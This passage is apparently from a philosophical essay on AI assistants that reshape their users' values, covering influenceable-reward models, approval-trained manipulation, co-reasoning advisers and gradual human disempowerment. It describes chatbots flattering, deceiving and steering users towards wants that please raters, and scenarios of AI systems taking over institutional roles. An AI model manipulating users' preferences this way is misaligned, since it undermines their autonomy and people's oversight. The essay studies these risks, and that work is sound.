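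Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, randomised trials and studies that cover several conversations. Anthropic has since let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and is publishing aggregate data. Following one person's values from autumn to spring would take volunteers willing to share their conversations and answer questions about them, since aggregates would not be enough.

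### Rosa asks whether she did right

Suppose Rosa has let the housing board's hearings lapse, and she asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. It tells her she did the right thing, because families now get homes sooner. When a colleague proposes bringing the hearings back, she asks whether she would be selfish to oppose him, and it tells her she wouldn't. A year later she asks it most such questions and has no regrets. Sharma and colleagues' method might rate her conversations as having moderate or severe potential to distort her values, but it would not detect any actualised distortion.

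Regret is an especially poor guide to a preference about who should decide. A man who sends a bad message soon sees the reply, but Rosa no longer decides the cases, so she may not see a bad outcome as something she did. If she starts to have doubts, she will probably ask the chatbot whether they are reasonable.

People's preferences about whom to turn to can change even if they never chose to rely on an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) recorded in advance whether people would rather talk to an AI or a human in various situations, and found that emotional support from an AI shifted preferences even when people had not chosen it. A study of Rosa would likewise need to record, before she began asking the chatbot, who she thought should settle questions of right and wrong.

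It would help even more if she had written down her own answer each time before asking. Her notes might show that she moved gradually towards the chatbot's view, perhaps for reasons she could state, or that she had agreed with it from the start. Or the entries might get shorter and then stop, because she no longer formed a view before she asked. In that case she would have lost some of her competence to apply her values, though the chatbot would not have replaced them, and she might not regret that loss either.

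## An assistant that changes what its user wants

Claude's users approved of conversations that could distort their values more often than they approved of conversations in general, and developers train AI systems partly on such approval. If a system's responses can change what people want, this training may favour responses that make people easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduced a formal model of this problem. Researchers can use it to ask exactly which of a person's preferences a system serves when those preferences change during the interaction.

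### Wants that the system can change

Engineers often model a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model contains the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. When the aim is to make a system act as its user wants, the reward function represents her wants, and it stays the same throughout.

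Carroll and colleagues allow the user's preferences to change by adding her cognitive state, written θ, to their model. θ covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be worth a lot to her in one cognitive state and nothing in another. If the system takes action a, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′.

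In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure counts as −100, because he still has his old preferences, and each later one counts as +100. Bob's original preferences favor never showing him such content, even if he comes to like it, while his new preferences favor always showing it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have.

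### Which Rosa does the assistant serve?

The same kind of arithmetic applies to handing over decisions. Suppose that each month the housing assistant can either leave Rosa's cases to her or decide them for her. At first she gets 10 points a month from deciding and 4 from delegating. Two months of delegation permanently change her wants, so that she gets 3 from deciding and 13 from delegating. If the assistant leaves the cases to her, her wants don't change.

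| Wants used as the standard | Delegating for ten months | Deciding for ten months |
|---|---|---|
| Her first wants | 10 × 4 = 40 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Her last wants, after delegating | 10 × 13 = 130 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| The wants she holds each month | (2 × 4) + (8 × 13) = 112 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

Some recommender systems learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over a long period. People click on what appeals to them at the time, so these systems roughly score each recommendation by what the user wants at that moment. By that standard, the assistant should delegate.

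Chatbot training often comes closer to using the last wants. People compare a model's responses after reading them, so they judge from whatever state of mind the responses have left them in. Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter and deceive, since training can reward a response for winning over the person who rates it. (Strictly, this kind of training would compare 130 with 100, because a Rosa who had gone on deciding would have ended with her original wants. Delegating still comes out ahead.)

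A developer might instead record what Rosa wants at the outset and train the assistant to satisfy that record, which favours leaving the cases to her. This approach has two faults, although it looks like the safest choice. The first is lock-in. If the developer first measured Rosa's wants in the third month, the record would show 3 and 13, and the assistant would go on delegating even if she later changed her mind. Measuring again every year might not help, because a contented Rosa would give the same answers.

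The other fault is that satisfying someone's first wants can change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant serving his first wants would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The month-by-month comparison is less reliable than it looks because it adds points from Rosa's old wants to points from her new ones, as though both used the same scale. If we doubled her old figures to 20 and 8, she would rank her options as before, but delegating would score 120 and deciding 200.

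The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. With the original figures, delegating and deciding tie at 60 points after six months, and delegating leads from the seventh. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases like this, where the user has two possible sets of wants and can't return to the first after changing. If her long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best she could get without it, a system that maximises reward over a long enough period will get the most by changing her. Her initial dislike of the change only affects how long that period has to be.

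An assistant that planned one month at a time would never start to delegate, because 4 is less than 10. But short horizons aren't reliably safe either. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but erodes her trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

We can't tell from these figures whether the change in Rosa is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem welcome. A lonely man might at first get 10 points from an evening at home and 4 from choir practice, but 3 and 13 after going to two practices. Few people would object if an assistant had talked him into going.

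A historical theory can explain the difference. The man learned what was good about singing with others by doing it, whereas Rosa may have learned nothing about whether hearings matter from two months without cases. The model records how likely each change is, but not whether the person had reasons for it. It also gives Rosa no explicit way to say how she is willing to have her preferences changed, such as by evidence but not by a heading in a summary.

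### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either leads to unwanted influence in some cases or makes the system too cautious to be useful. One objective uses the wants a person would have had without the system, but this could still push the reluctant poet into poetry. Another uses a single privileged set of wants, such as those the person would have without biases, but someone has to decide which set to privilege.

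They propose that a policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function θ the user could come to have. That is, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every such θ, where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under θ. Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one for which any alternative that scores higher on one reward function scores lower on another.

For Rosa's assistant, inaction means leaving the cases to her. If it takes over for k months, the total by her first wants is 100 − 6k, so even one month of delegation scores below inaction's 100 and fails. Only complete inaction passes, although it scores only 30 by the wants she would have after delegating. Inaction always passes because the rule compares it with itself. Any other policy must score at least as well as inaction by every set of wants the user might come to have.

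The rule would also keep the lonely man at home. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system. That seems reasonable for a housing board, which can keep deciding its own cases, but it is harder to accept for a tutor or a therapist, whose work is largely to change people in ways they may not yet want.

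How much the rule protects Rosa depends on when someone applies it. Suppose a new supplier takes over in the third month, when she already prefers delegating and nothing will bring back her old wants. Delegating now scores 13 and deciding scores 3 under every set of wants she could still have, so delegating satisfies the rule. By then it may also be unclear what counts as inaction. If the town has stopped scheduling hearings, doing nothing could mean letting the system continue.

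### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that following the rule would often mean doing nothing. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they look for limits on it.

Their model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences. It also separates the system's actions from the way it presents information and frames options, which designers and institutions control. In Rosa's case, drafting a decision is an action, while listing hearings under "delays" is a matter of presentation. Kanwal and Tran want the system to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

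- **Inner coherence:** it must not cause too much conflict among her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by her final preferences.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not become less accurate.
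- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran measure reflective endorsement by how strongly the person, at the end of the period, would prefer that things had gone differently in some readily available way. Judged by the preferences Rosa has after ten months of delegation, what happened scores 130 points, the highest possible. She would change nothing, so the assistant passes. It would also pass Frankfurt's test if it had shaped her approval as well as her desire.

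The constraint can even count against an assistant that holds back. Suppose the assistant respects Rosa's wishes for five months and only then begins to delegate. By her final wants, that history scores (5 × 3) + (5 × 13) = 80, and she may regret the months she spent on hearings. She would have no such regret if the assistant had taken over immediately.

Kanwal and Tran mention that one could require endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. If that period included the first two months, Rosa's original objections would count. But so would the lonely man's objections to choir practice, and designers would have to decide how much weight to give them.

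Two of the other constraints give Rosa little protection. Inner coherence may favour deeper influence, because changing only her desire to decide leaves it in conflict with her values, while changing her values too removes the conflict. Epistemic integrity covers factual errors, but her summaries were accurate. Empowerment is more promising, because it could keep the hearings going while the system is uncertain about what she wants. But once Rosa is content, her clear and consistent answers will give the system less reason to be uncertain.

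Bounded influence limits the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under a baseline, whether or not Rosa approves. One limit applies to the distance at any moment and another to the total over time. If Rosa's original wants are (10, 4) and her later wants are (3, 13), adding the two differences gives a distance of 7 + 9 = 16. Compared with a baseline in which the assistant leaves her alone, she is 16 points away in each of the last eight months, a total of 128.

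If the baseline is a human clerk who would have taken over the same cases and changed Rosa's wants in the same way, the distance is zero throughout, and the assistant passes however strict the limits are. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context. It may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They leave the choice open, though it can determine whether the assistant passes. Choosing a baseline for Rosa requires deciding which influences on a board member are ordinary, and that is much of what historical theories of autonomy were trying to work out.

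A no-intervention baseline can also protect the wrong preferences, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that it is inadequate when a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. An assistant would use up its allowance of influence by helping Hill's deferential wife take her own interests seriously, but would use none of it by leaving her deference alone.

Distance also doesn't depend on how a change occurred. Rosa might move the same 16 points whether she studied two hundred old cases and concluded that the system was fairer or simply absorbed the heading. The limit on total influence has one advantage over Mele's later condition, because it can apply to three years of small changes. But it counts a lasting change again every month, so a shift of 1 point that lasts 128 months uses as much of the allowance as Rosa's shift of 16 points over eight months.

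### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

An assistant could also discuss an apparent change with the user. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personalised adviser that keeps one model of who its user is and another of who she hopes to become. Its advice aims to bring her closer to the person she hopes to become. When her values seem to change, the adviser faces what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. It can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt those she now professes.

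In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian asks an adviser whether to eat the meat a generous host has offered. The adviser refers to her ideal of giving up meat, and she replies that this isn't her ideal. The adviser's model of her may have been wrong, or her values may have changed. She may also still hold the ideal but disown it, either to excuse a lapse or because she misunderstands her own values.

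Ordinary inconsistency makes these explanations hard to tell apart. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Among 404 people who took part in at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. An adviser that revised its model of a user's preferences after every new answer would sometimes be responding to random variation.

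An assistant that holds its user to her old values isn't neutral either. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that learn a user's values from her past and draw her back towards them. If such an assistant updates slowly, it can keep her values from adapting as her circumstances change. Because she trusts an assistant that agrees with her, she may keep using it even when neither has kept up with changes in the world. The pull towards past values is an assumption of the model, not a finding, but it is plausible for an adviser that someone consults every day.

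Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask the vegetarian what she used to believe, what she felt when it gave its advice, and what has changed. If the change is abrupt, important and poorly explained, she has to say more before the adviser updates its model, though it never vetoes her decision. She has to justify only the claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. Feeling that she has betrayed herself suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change, but neither is conclusive.

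Rosa would do well in such a conversation. Her change was gradual, she can explain it, and she feels estranged from her old view. By Lang's criteria, these are signs that her values have really changed, and they have. The criteria are good at distinguishing a change of values from a moment of weakness, but they do less to show whether the new values are her own. They would raise more questions about a sudden conversion after one moving hearing than about a gradual change produced by three years of slanted summaries.

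Lang treats the adviser's own influence separately, as the Interference Problem. A user may accept a false description of herself because she thinks the adviser knows her better than she does, and then grow to fit it. Lang suggests that advisers should by default influence people as little as they can, and points out that advertisers, friends and relatives already influence us constantly. It would also help to build this concern into co-reasoning, for example by having the adviser ask for a fuller explanation whenever a user's new values match what it has been telling her.

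In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) replies that co-reasoning overlooks differences in power. In a passage Lang quotes, Queloz imagines the adviser telling a user that her present view is an outlier because she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. The adviser may be wrong, but its superhuman recall makes it hard to resist.

In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang answers that strong evidence should be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives all remembered the user feeling differently, the user should take that seriously too. But those thirty people can check one another's memories, and most of them didn't help form the user's view. Suppose Rosa has told the assistant 132 times that she is content, and one evening she begins to doubt it. The record is good evidence that she has been content, but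 it can't show that her contentment is her own, because the assistant helped produce every entry.

Queloz mainly worries that powerful people could use advisers to manipulate users. Lang replies that a properly personalised adviser takes in information only from its user, so outsiders could steer the user only through the basic theoretical assumptions they built into it. He regards making companies comply as a separate problem. Lang's design would stop a company from secretly feeding the adviser its own views, but not influence that the adviser had picked up in training.

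Queloz also fears that personal advice will turn political problems into matters of self-improvement. If Rosa misses her vote, an adviser might help her accept the loss when she could have petitioned the council. Lang says this depends on the user's values, since someone with political aims could use the adviser to pursue them. Lang's reply is fair for a user who arrives with such aims, but it is less reassuring if the adviser has already weakened them.

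### Manipulation that nobody intends

A shift like Rosa's could come from training alone, without anyone at the company having thought about hearings. Suppose developers reward the assistant when board members approve of its summaries. Members who read summaries that list hearings as delays gradually become less bothered when a hearing lapses, so those summaries get slightly more approval over time. Training then makes the assistant list hearings as delays more often.

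Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. "Targeting" and "exploiting" most naturally describe what someone with an aim does. On that reading, nobody manipulated Rosa unless the assistant has aims in the relevant sense, or the developers discovered the effect and decided to keep using it.

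Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, notes that a definition based on hidden influence could in principle cover unintended cases, though he thinks the view makes more sense if someone hides the influence on purpose. His main objection is that manipulation needn't be hidden. He uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father repeatedly tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York. He does this to make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip even though she can see what he is doing.

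Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he changes "careless" to "indifferent", because many manipulators plan very carefully but don't care whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. For example, someone may share a fake news story to show which group she belongs to, without caring whether it tells her readers anything true. Klenk's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* covers only influence that isn't accidental, but this can include systems that influence people without anyone intending them to.

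The two accounts agree about some versions of Rosa's story. If a programmer typed "delays" out of habit and nothing ever selected the word for its effects, it influenced her by accident, and this isn't manipulation on either account. It counts as manipulation on both if the supplier chose the word to make boards gradually give up hearings without noticing. The accounts disagree when training selected the heading because it raised approval. Nobody intended to change Rosa's values, but the heading is there because of its effect on readers, whether or not it helps them understand their work. This looks like manipulation on Klenk's account.

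Klenk's account may cover too much. Training on approval could also produce an excellent summary that gives Rosa a good reason, one she had overlooked, to care about waiting times. Approval, and not any concern with her reasons, would still explain why the assistant produced that summary. But it would be odd to say that a preference she formed by weighing that reason was not her own. Klenk and Hancock (2019) allow for such cases in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They argue against Susser and his co-authors that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so empirical research is needed to show that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

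This suggests that historical theories can assess Rosa's preference without first settling what manipulation is. Bypassing, in Mele's sense, doesn't require intention. Neither does covert influence in Colburn's sense, because a heading's influence could depend on its going unnoticed even if nobody hid it. If either theory also required intention, whether Rosa's preference was her own could depend on a conversation in the supplier's office, even though she had read the same summaries and responded in the same way.

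Intention could matter on Christman's theory, but only by changing how Rosa reacts. She might not mind if she learned that the heading was a by-product of training, but feel alienated from her contentment if she learned that someone had planned it. Or she might find the by-product worse, because nobody had given her any thought.

On Enoch's view, what matters is whether the supplier wronged Rosa, and it could have done so without intending to change her. If the supplier knew that approval training could shift people's values and never checked whether this had happened, it might have wronged her through negligence. Klenk's account, which doesn't require intention, fits such a case better than one that does.

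The supplier could check by training a second version of the assistant, rewarded for how well board members could answer questions about the cases after reading its summaries, including questions about what the applicants had wanted to say. If the version trained on approval used the heading "delays" and the second version did not, that would be good evidence that the heading survived because readers liked its effects and not because it helped them understand the cases. The supplier would then know something about the history of Rosa's preference that she could not have discovered by examining her own mind, and it would have to decide whether to tell her.

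## A population that comes to accept a smaller role

Rosa's contentment concerns a single seat on a housing board. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people everywhere lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, while AI changes the culture that shapes what they want. AI systems take over one useful job after another, without a revolt, until institutions no longer need the people who live under them.

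### How people could lose influence while living well

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and unintentionally, because institutions depend on their work and cooperation. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. It would have less reason to do so if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, much as some states funded by oil are less attentive to their citizens.

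Of the parts of this scenario, culture bears most directly on preferences because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, it shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. The modern Western idea that a good life depends on individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible in many earlier societies. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems also create, select and pass on stories, news and advice, an idea could spread because those systems handle it easily, whether or not it benefits people.

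In the milder version of the scenario, people rely on AI companions, advisers and therapists, and human artists work in niche markets or direct what AI produces. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the cultural side of this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be far less able to steer culture.

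"Losing power" can mean several things, and Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example by finding food and shelter or forming relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

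The milder scenario mainly involves disenfranchisement, since people could have comfortable homes and good friends but almost no effect on where their society is going. It might not involve domination. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. If consent helps make power legitimate, it matters how people came to consent.

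Bales adds in a note that AI systems could also gain power by shaping what people want and believe. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, because people would still be making the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar issues. People might stop wanting a say before or after they lose it, and only the second case resembles the fox and the grapes.

### Reasons to doubt the scenario

Kulveit and colleagues support their scenario with arguments and historical comparisons, but they offer no measurements of people losing influence. The scenario also depends on AI replacing people in almost everything institutions need them for. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI could do those other tasks too. This is plausible for most office work but less obvious for juries, since people may want human jurors even if AI could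 do the job.

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. His conclusion applies only partly here, because he is discussing AI systems that seize power. In the gradual scenario, people hand power to AI systems, whether or not those systems seek it.

Institutions might also keep one another in check. If AI took most jobs, for example, the state could tax the profits and share out the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. That dependence is a danger, but it doesn't show that the state would abuse its position.

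People who lost influence might never accept the loss. They might become resigned, as Breakey expects of powerless people, but still want a say. And in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot hardly changed anyone's politics. But eight weeks is short, and the chatbot was only one influence among many. Decades of AI-made news, entertainment and companionship might do more. Customer satisfaction would not be good evidence either way, because an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create or narrow, as Ruan (2026) points out in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*.

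Widespread acceptance is therefore only a possibility. It would matter a great deal, because people content with a smaller role have no reason to try to regain a larger one.

### Eight approved steps

Suppose we could measure a woman's influence over the decisions that affect her, and it fell from 100 to 20 in eight steps of 10. At each level, she accepts a drop of up to 15 but no more. She therefore accepts every step, even though at 100 she would have refused anything below 85.

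She need not be irrational. Christman requires a person's preferences to be transitive, and hers are, because at every point she prefers more influence to less. Her acceptance is not transitive, since she would accept a drop in influence from 100 to 90, and then from 90 to 80, but not from 100 to 80. Christman's requirement doesn't rule this out, because accepting a loss is different from preferring it.

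She also applies the same rule throughout, but to a lower level each year. If a pollster asked her each year whether the latest change was acceptable, she would say yes all eight times, and her attitude would look stable. If the pollster instead asked each year whether 20 would be acceptable, she would say no at every level from 100 down to 40, and yes only at 30, when one step remained.

Other rules would have stopped the decline. A woman who accepted a total loss of up to 15 from her starting point would agree to 90 and refuse 80. One who insisted on keeping at least 50 would approve five steps and refuse the sixth. So small steps add up to a large loss only if people compare each one with their current position, which is easy to do once they have forgotten what things used to be like.

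The woman's acceptance of 20 may be her own despite her earlier refusal, because people often change in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or dinner together, yet after several decades a couple have preferences and plans that neither could have imagined at the start. If someone had described her future marriage to a woman on her first date, including everything she would give up for it, she might have left, but that doesn't show that the marriage isn't hers.

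On the other hand, someone can approve every part of something without approving the whole. A man can approve each of his purchases in December and still be appalled by the bill in January, because he never considered the total.

At every dinner, the couple learn something about each other that helps them decide whether to have another, and for a long time either can leave without losing much. The woman losing influence may also learn something when she goes from 70 to 60, if she sees that the decisions she no longer makes turn out well. But unlike the couple, she also gets less practice in making decisions, which she needs in order to judge the next step, and she may not be able to go back.

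It also matters why the steps are small. If officials know that people will refuse any loss greater than 15, and choose steps of 10 for that reason, they have arranged the decline so that nobody objects. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, nobody has to plan the small steps. Offices adopt new software a piece at a time because that is how they usually do it.

As with Rosa, the result of Christman's test may depend on how we describe the woman's history. "You agreed to eight modest changes" is accurate, and so is "You gave up four-fifths of your influence, which you would once have refused." An adequate history should surely include the total loss. But she is now used to having 20, so hearing the total might not trouble her.

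The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised a similar difficulty in a note to *Big Decisions* (2006). A man hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. He had disapproved of the preferences he would acquire, but approved of them once he had them. Ullmann-Margalit asks who can say whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf. The man had at least considered the whole change before making it, whereas nobody offered the woman a choice between 100 and 20.

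Approving each step therefore does not amount to approving the whole history. It comes closer if the woman knew early on where the steps might lead, if someone asked her from time to time about their combined effect, and if she could have reversed them.

In a population, each generation could accept the changes of its own time without anyone accepting the whole decline, so there may be nobody to ask about the whole. If the decline happens in eight steps of ten years each, it takes eighty years. Someone who comes of age when influence stands at 60 can approve at most the last four steps, and most of those who approved the first four will be dead before the last.

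### No single source

Rosa could, with some effort, trace her change of mind to a heading in the assistant's summaries, but in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, no single company or system is responsible. Companies resist regulation to protect their profits, states race to adopt AI, and people with AI partners try to make such relationships respectable. Each acts for ordinary reasons, and the effects reinforce one another. For instance, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on changing public opinion and the law.

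Anton, a retired bus driver in Rosa's town, used to attend every council consultation. Fifteen years later he is happy to leave such things to the council's systems. The local paper, which an AI now writes, reports decisions only after the council has made them. The pensions chatbot solves his problems faster than his councillor did. His AI companion changes the subject when politics upsets him, and the comedies it recommends make fun of public meetings. His friends have stopped going, for much the same reasons.

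Suppose Anton's wish for a say has fallen by 80 points, and twenty such influences took away 4 points each. He can honestly say of each one that it made hardly any difference and that he doesn't mind it, but he may feel that something has happened to him when he considers them together. Christman's test refers to the "historical processes" behind a value, in the plural, but doesn't specify how to group them.

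Considering the influences together seems better, because Anton would want to know why he stopped caring, and no single influence explains that. But then someone has to decide which influences to include. A full account of those fifteen years would also include his wife's death and his bad knee. Leaving these out and connecting the rest would require a theory of how the economy, culture and the state affect one another, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues propose. Anton might reject his contentment only if he believed their theory, and whether the contentment was his own would then depend partly on a disputed claim in social science.

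The influences on him also differ in whether they gave him good reasons. The pensions chatbot really was quicker, which gave him a reason to rely less on his councillor, but the comedies gave him no reason to think public meetings useless. If half the influences worked by giving him good reasons, they might account for 40 of the 80 points, and we could perhaps call his contentment partly his own. This fits De Marco's suggestion that such things come in degrees. There may be no injustice of the kind Enoch looks for, since each company and office could have acted within its rights.

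This kind of change would be hard to detect by experiment. Comparing Rosa's board with the neighbouring town's would not reveal it if every town has similar newspapers, chatbots and companions. If researchers took one product away from some randomly chosen people, they would find an effect of about 4 points, or none if the other influences made up for it. After twenty careful experiments, one for each product, they could conclude that none of the products was responsible, even though together the products had changed Anton's mind.

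Kulveit and colleagues also say that we often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a whole society serves its people. They suggest tracking measures such as how much popular culture people still create, how close their relationships with AI become, and how hard laws are to understand. These measures could show that people were losing influence, but not why they had stopped minding. Surveys that asked people every few years, in the same words, whether they would accept a particular arrangement described in full could at least show when their answers changed.

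### People with no values from before AI

Anton's granddaughter Lena has had an AI tutor since she was four and an AI companion since she was nine. She has never wanted a say in what the council does and finds it odd that her grandfather once did. Her preference isn't adaptive, because she never lost a wish for influence. Mele's later condition protects long-standing values from sudden change, but she had none to protect. An AI system that served her first preferences would be serving preferences that AI had helped to form. Unlike the instant agents philosophers imagine, she has a history, but it contains no earlier values to compare with her current ones.

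AI shaped Lena's indifference, but other people shaped Anton's love of public meetings when he was too young to judge it, so AI's influence alone may not show that her indifference isn't her own. Mortimer (2025), in *Becoming authentic*, raises this difficulty for the whole idea of an authentic self. The ways people shape themselves depend on preferences they got from the circumstances they happened to grow up in, so the self may be entirely arbitrary.

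His main example is Hana, a teenager whose parents and community have always controlled her and who feels that her values aren't really hers. She thinks of going abroad or to college to become her own person. But if she relies on her present values to decide, her upbringing still controls her indirectly, and if she ignores them, she has no basis for deciding. Rebelling wouldn't solve this. In another example, Kai leaves a homophobic town to live openly as a gay man, then wonders whether this identity is his own either, since he inherited the categories he uses to understand it. Similarly, Lena could give up AI for a year, but she might have learned about "digital fasting" from her companion.

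Mortimer turns the difficulty into a paradox:

1. A person's authentic self is the part of her that results from her own authentic control over who she became.
2. She exercises control authentically only if what she does expresses her authentic self.
3. Everyone starts life wholly dependent on others, without an authentic self.

It follows that nobody can ever become authentic. Gradual progress is impossible too, because even the smallest step towards an authentic self would require some authentic control, which would itself require some authentic self. A child can't start from her inborn traits, because she didn't choose those either.

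Mortimer avoids the problem by denying that the self belongs to one individual. Drawing on the Japanese philosopher Yasuo Deguchi, he argues that other people are literally parts of a person's self. On this view, a young child acts authentically when she relies on parents who love her, because they are part of who she is. Hana can begin again by thinking through her options with a friend, the case worker who is helping her escape an abusive household.

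This doesn't make every influence authentic. Mortimer excludes Hana's abusive family, because involving them would undermine her control over her own life. He also thinks a capable adult is less authentic if she relies on others as uncritically as a child does, because her abilities and relationships have changed.

We could also escape the paradox by rejecting its first premise. Christman asks how someone with the right abilities would respond to her history now, and a child can acquire those abilities from others before any of her values count as her own. So his theory doesn't require people to have made themselves, and the paradox is a problem only for theories that require this from the start. But Christman still faces a weaker version of the problem, since Lena would respond to her history with values she got from that history.

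Mortimer suspects that his argument extends to things other than people, but he doesn't claim that it does. If it does, an AI companion could be part of Lena's self, as the case worker is part of Hana's. He also imagines a "perfect chooser" who tells someone through a hidden earpiece which option is best in every decision. He thinks that a person who always obeyed would not be fully engaged in her own life, however well it went. Lena's companion would be more like the case worker if it helped her think, and more like the perfect chooser if it told her what to do.

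Relying on trusted people may not help Lena much either if they all grew up with the same systems. Her friends could be kind and honest and still tell her nothing she hasn't already heard from her companion. The case worker is useful to Hana partly because she comes from outside the family.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, also reject the idea that the self has fixed interests of its own. They describe the self as a continuous process of becoming, through dealings with other people, places and tools. Preferences first arise in that process. If so, the question of what Lena would have wanted without AI may have no answer, just as the question of what Anton would have wanted without parents or a language has none. A theory that measures influence by how far it moves someone from an uninfluenced self would then have no baseline.

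Schiller and colleagues don't conclude that all relationships are equally good for people. They are interested in "interception", in which an assistant acts before the user does. A human assistant has her own life and point of view, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user and helps maintain the setting in which the user acts. Developers don't want such assistants to surprise their users.

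Suppose the council sends out a consultation and Lena's assistant answers it before she reads it, in line with what she has said before. She would recognise the answer as one she might have given. But she has had no occasion to wonder whether she wanted to be consulted, so unlike the fox, which lost a desire it already had, she has never had the chance to form one.

For people like Lena, it may be more useful to ask about their competence than about the origins of their preferences. Can she describe a town in which residents decide more than they do in hers? Has she ever seen someone change a decision by speaking up? Could she run a meeting if she wanted to? These questions don't assume that an upbringing with AI is worse than any other. An AI tutor that had its pupils run a mock council every year might leave them better able to judge than Anton was at their age, when he went to meetings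 because his father did.

### Drifting into acceptance

Neither Anton nor Lena ever decided to accept a smaller role. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an early version of her essay on big decisions, provides a way to describe this. A person opts when she makes a choice that will change her basic beliefs and values and that she can't take back. The option she rejects stays with her afterwards, as a measure of how her life has gone. She must also believe two things at the time:

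- She has a genuine choice between at least two workable alternatives.
- Her decision will change her at the core and be irrevocable.

Edward VIII may have opted when he gave up the throne to marry. A person converts when she knows that her life is about to change but feels that there is no other way. She usually comes to see her old life as wrong. A person drifts when she makes choices without realising that they are permanently changing her life.

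Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes opting, which involves a sharp break, from drifting, in which small changes gradually alter everyone. The woman who went from 100 to 20 in eight steps drifted. She could have opted only if someone had offered her the whole decline at once. Rosa is a mixed case because she drifted into her new view but, like a convert, now sees her old insistence on hearings as vanity.

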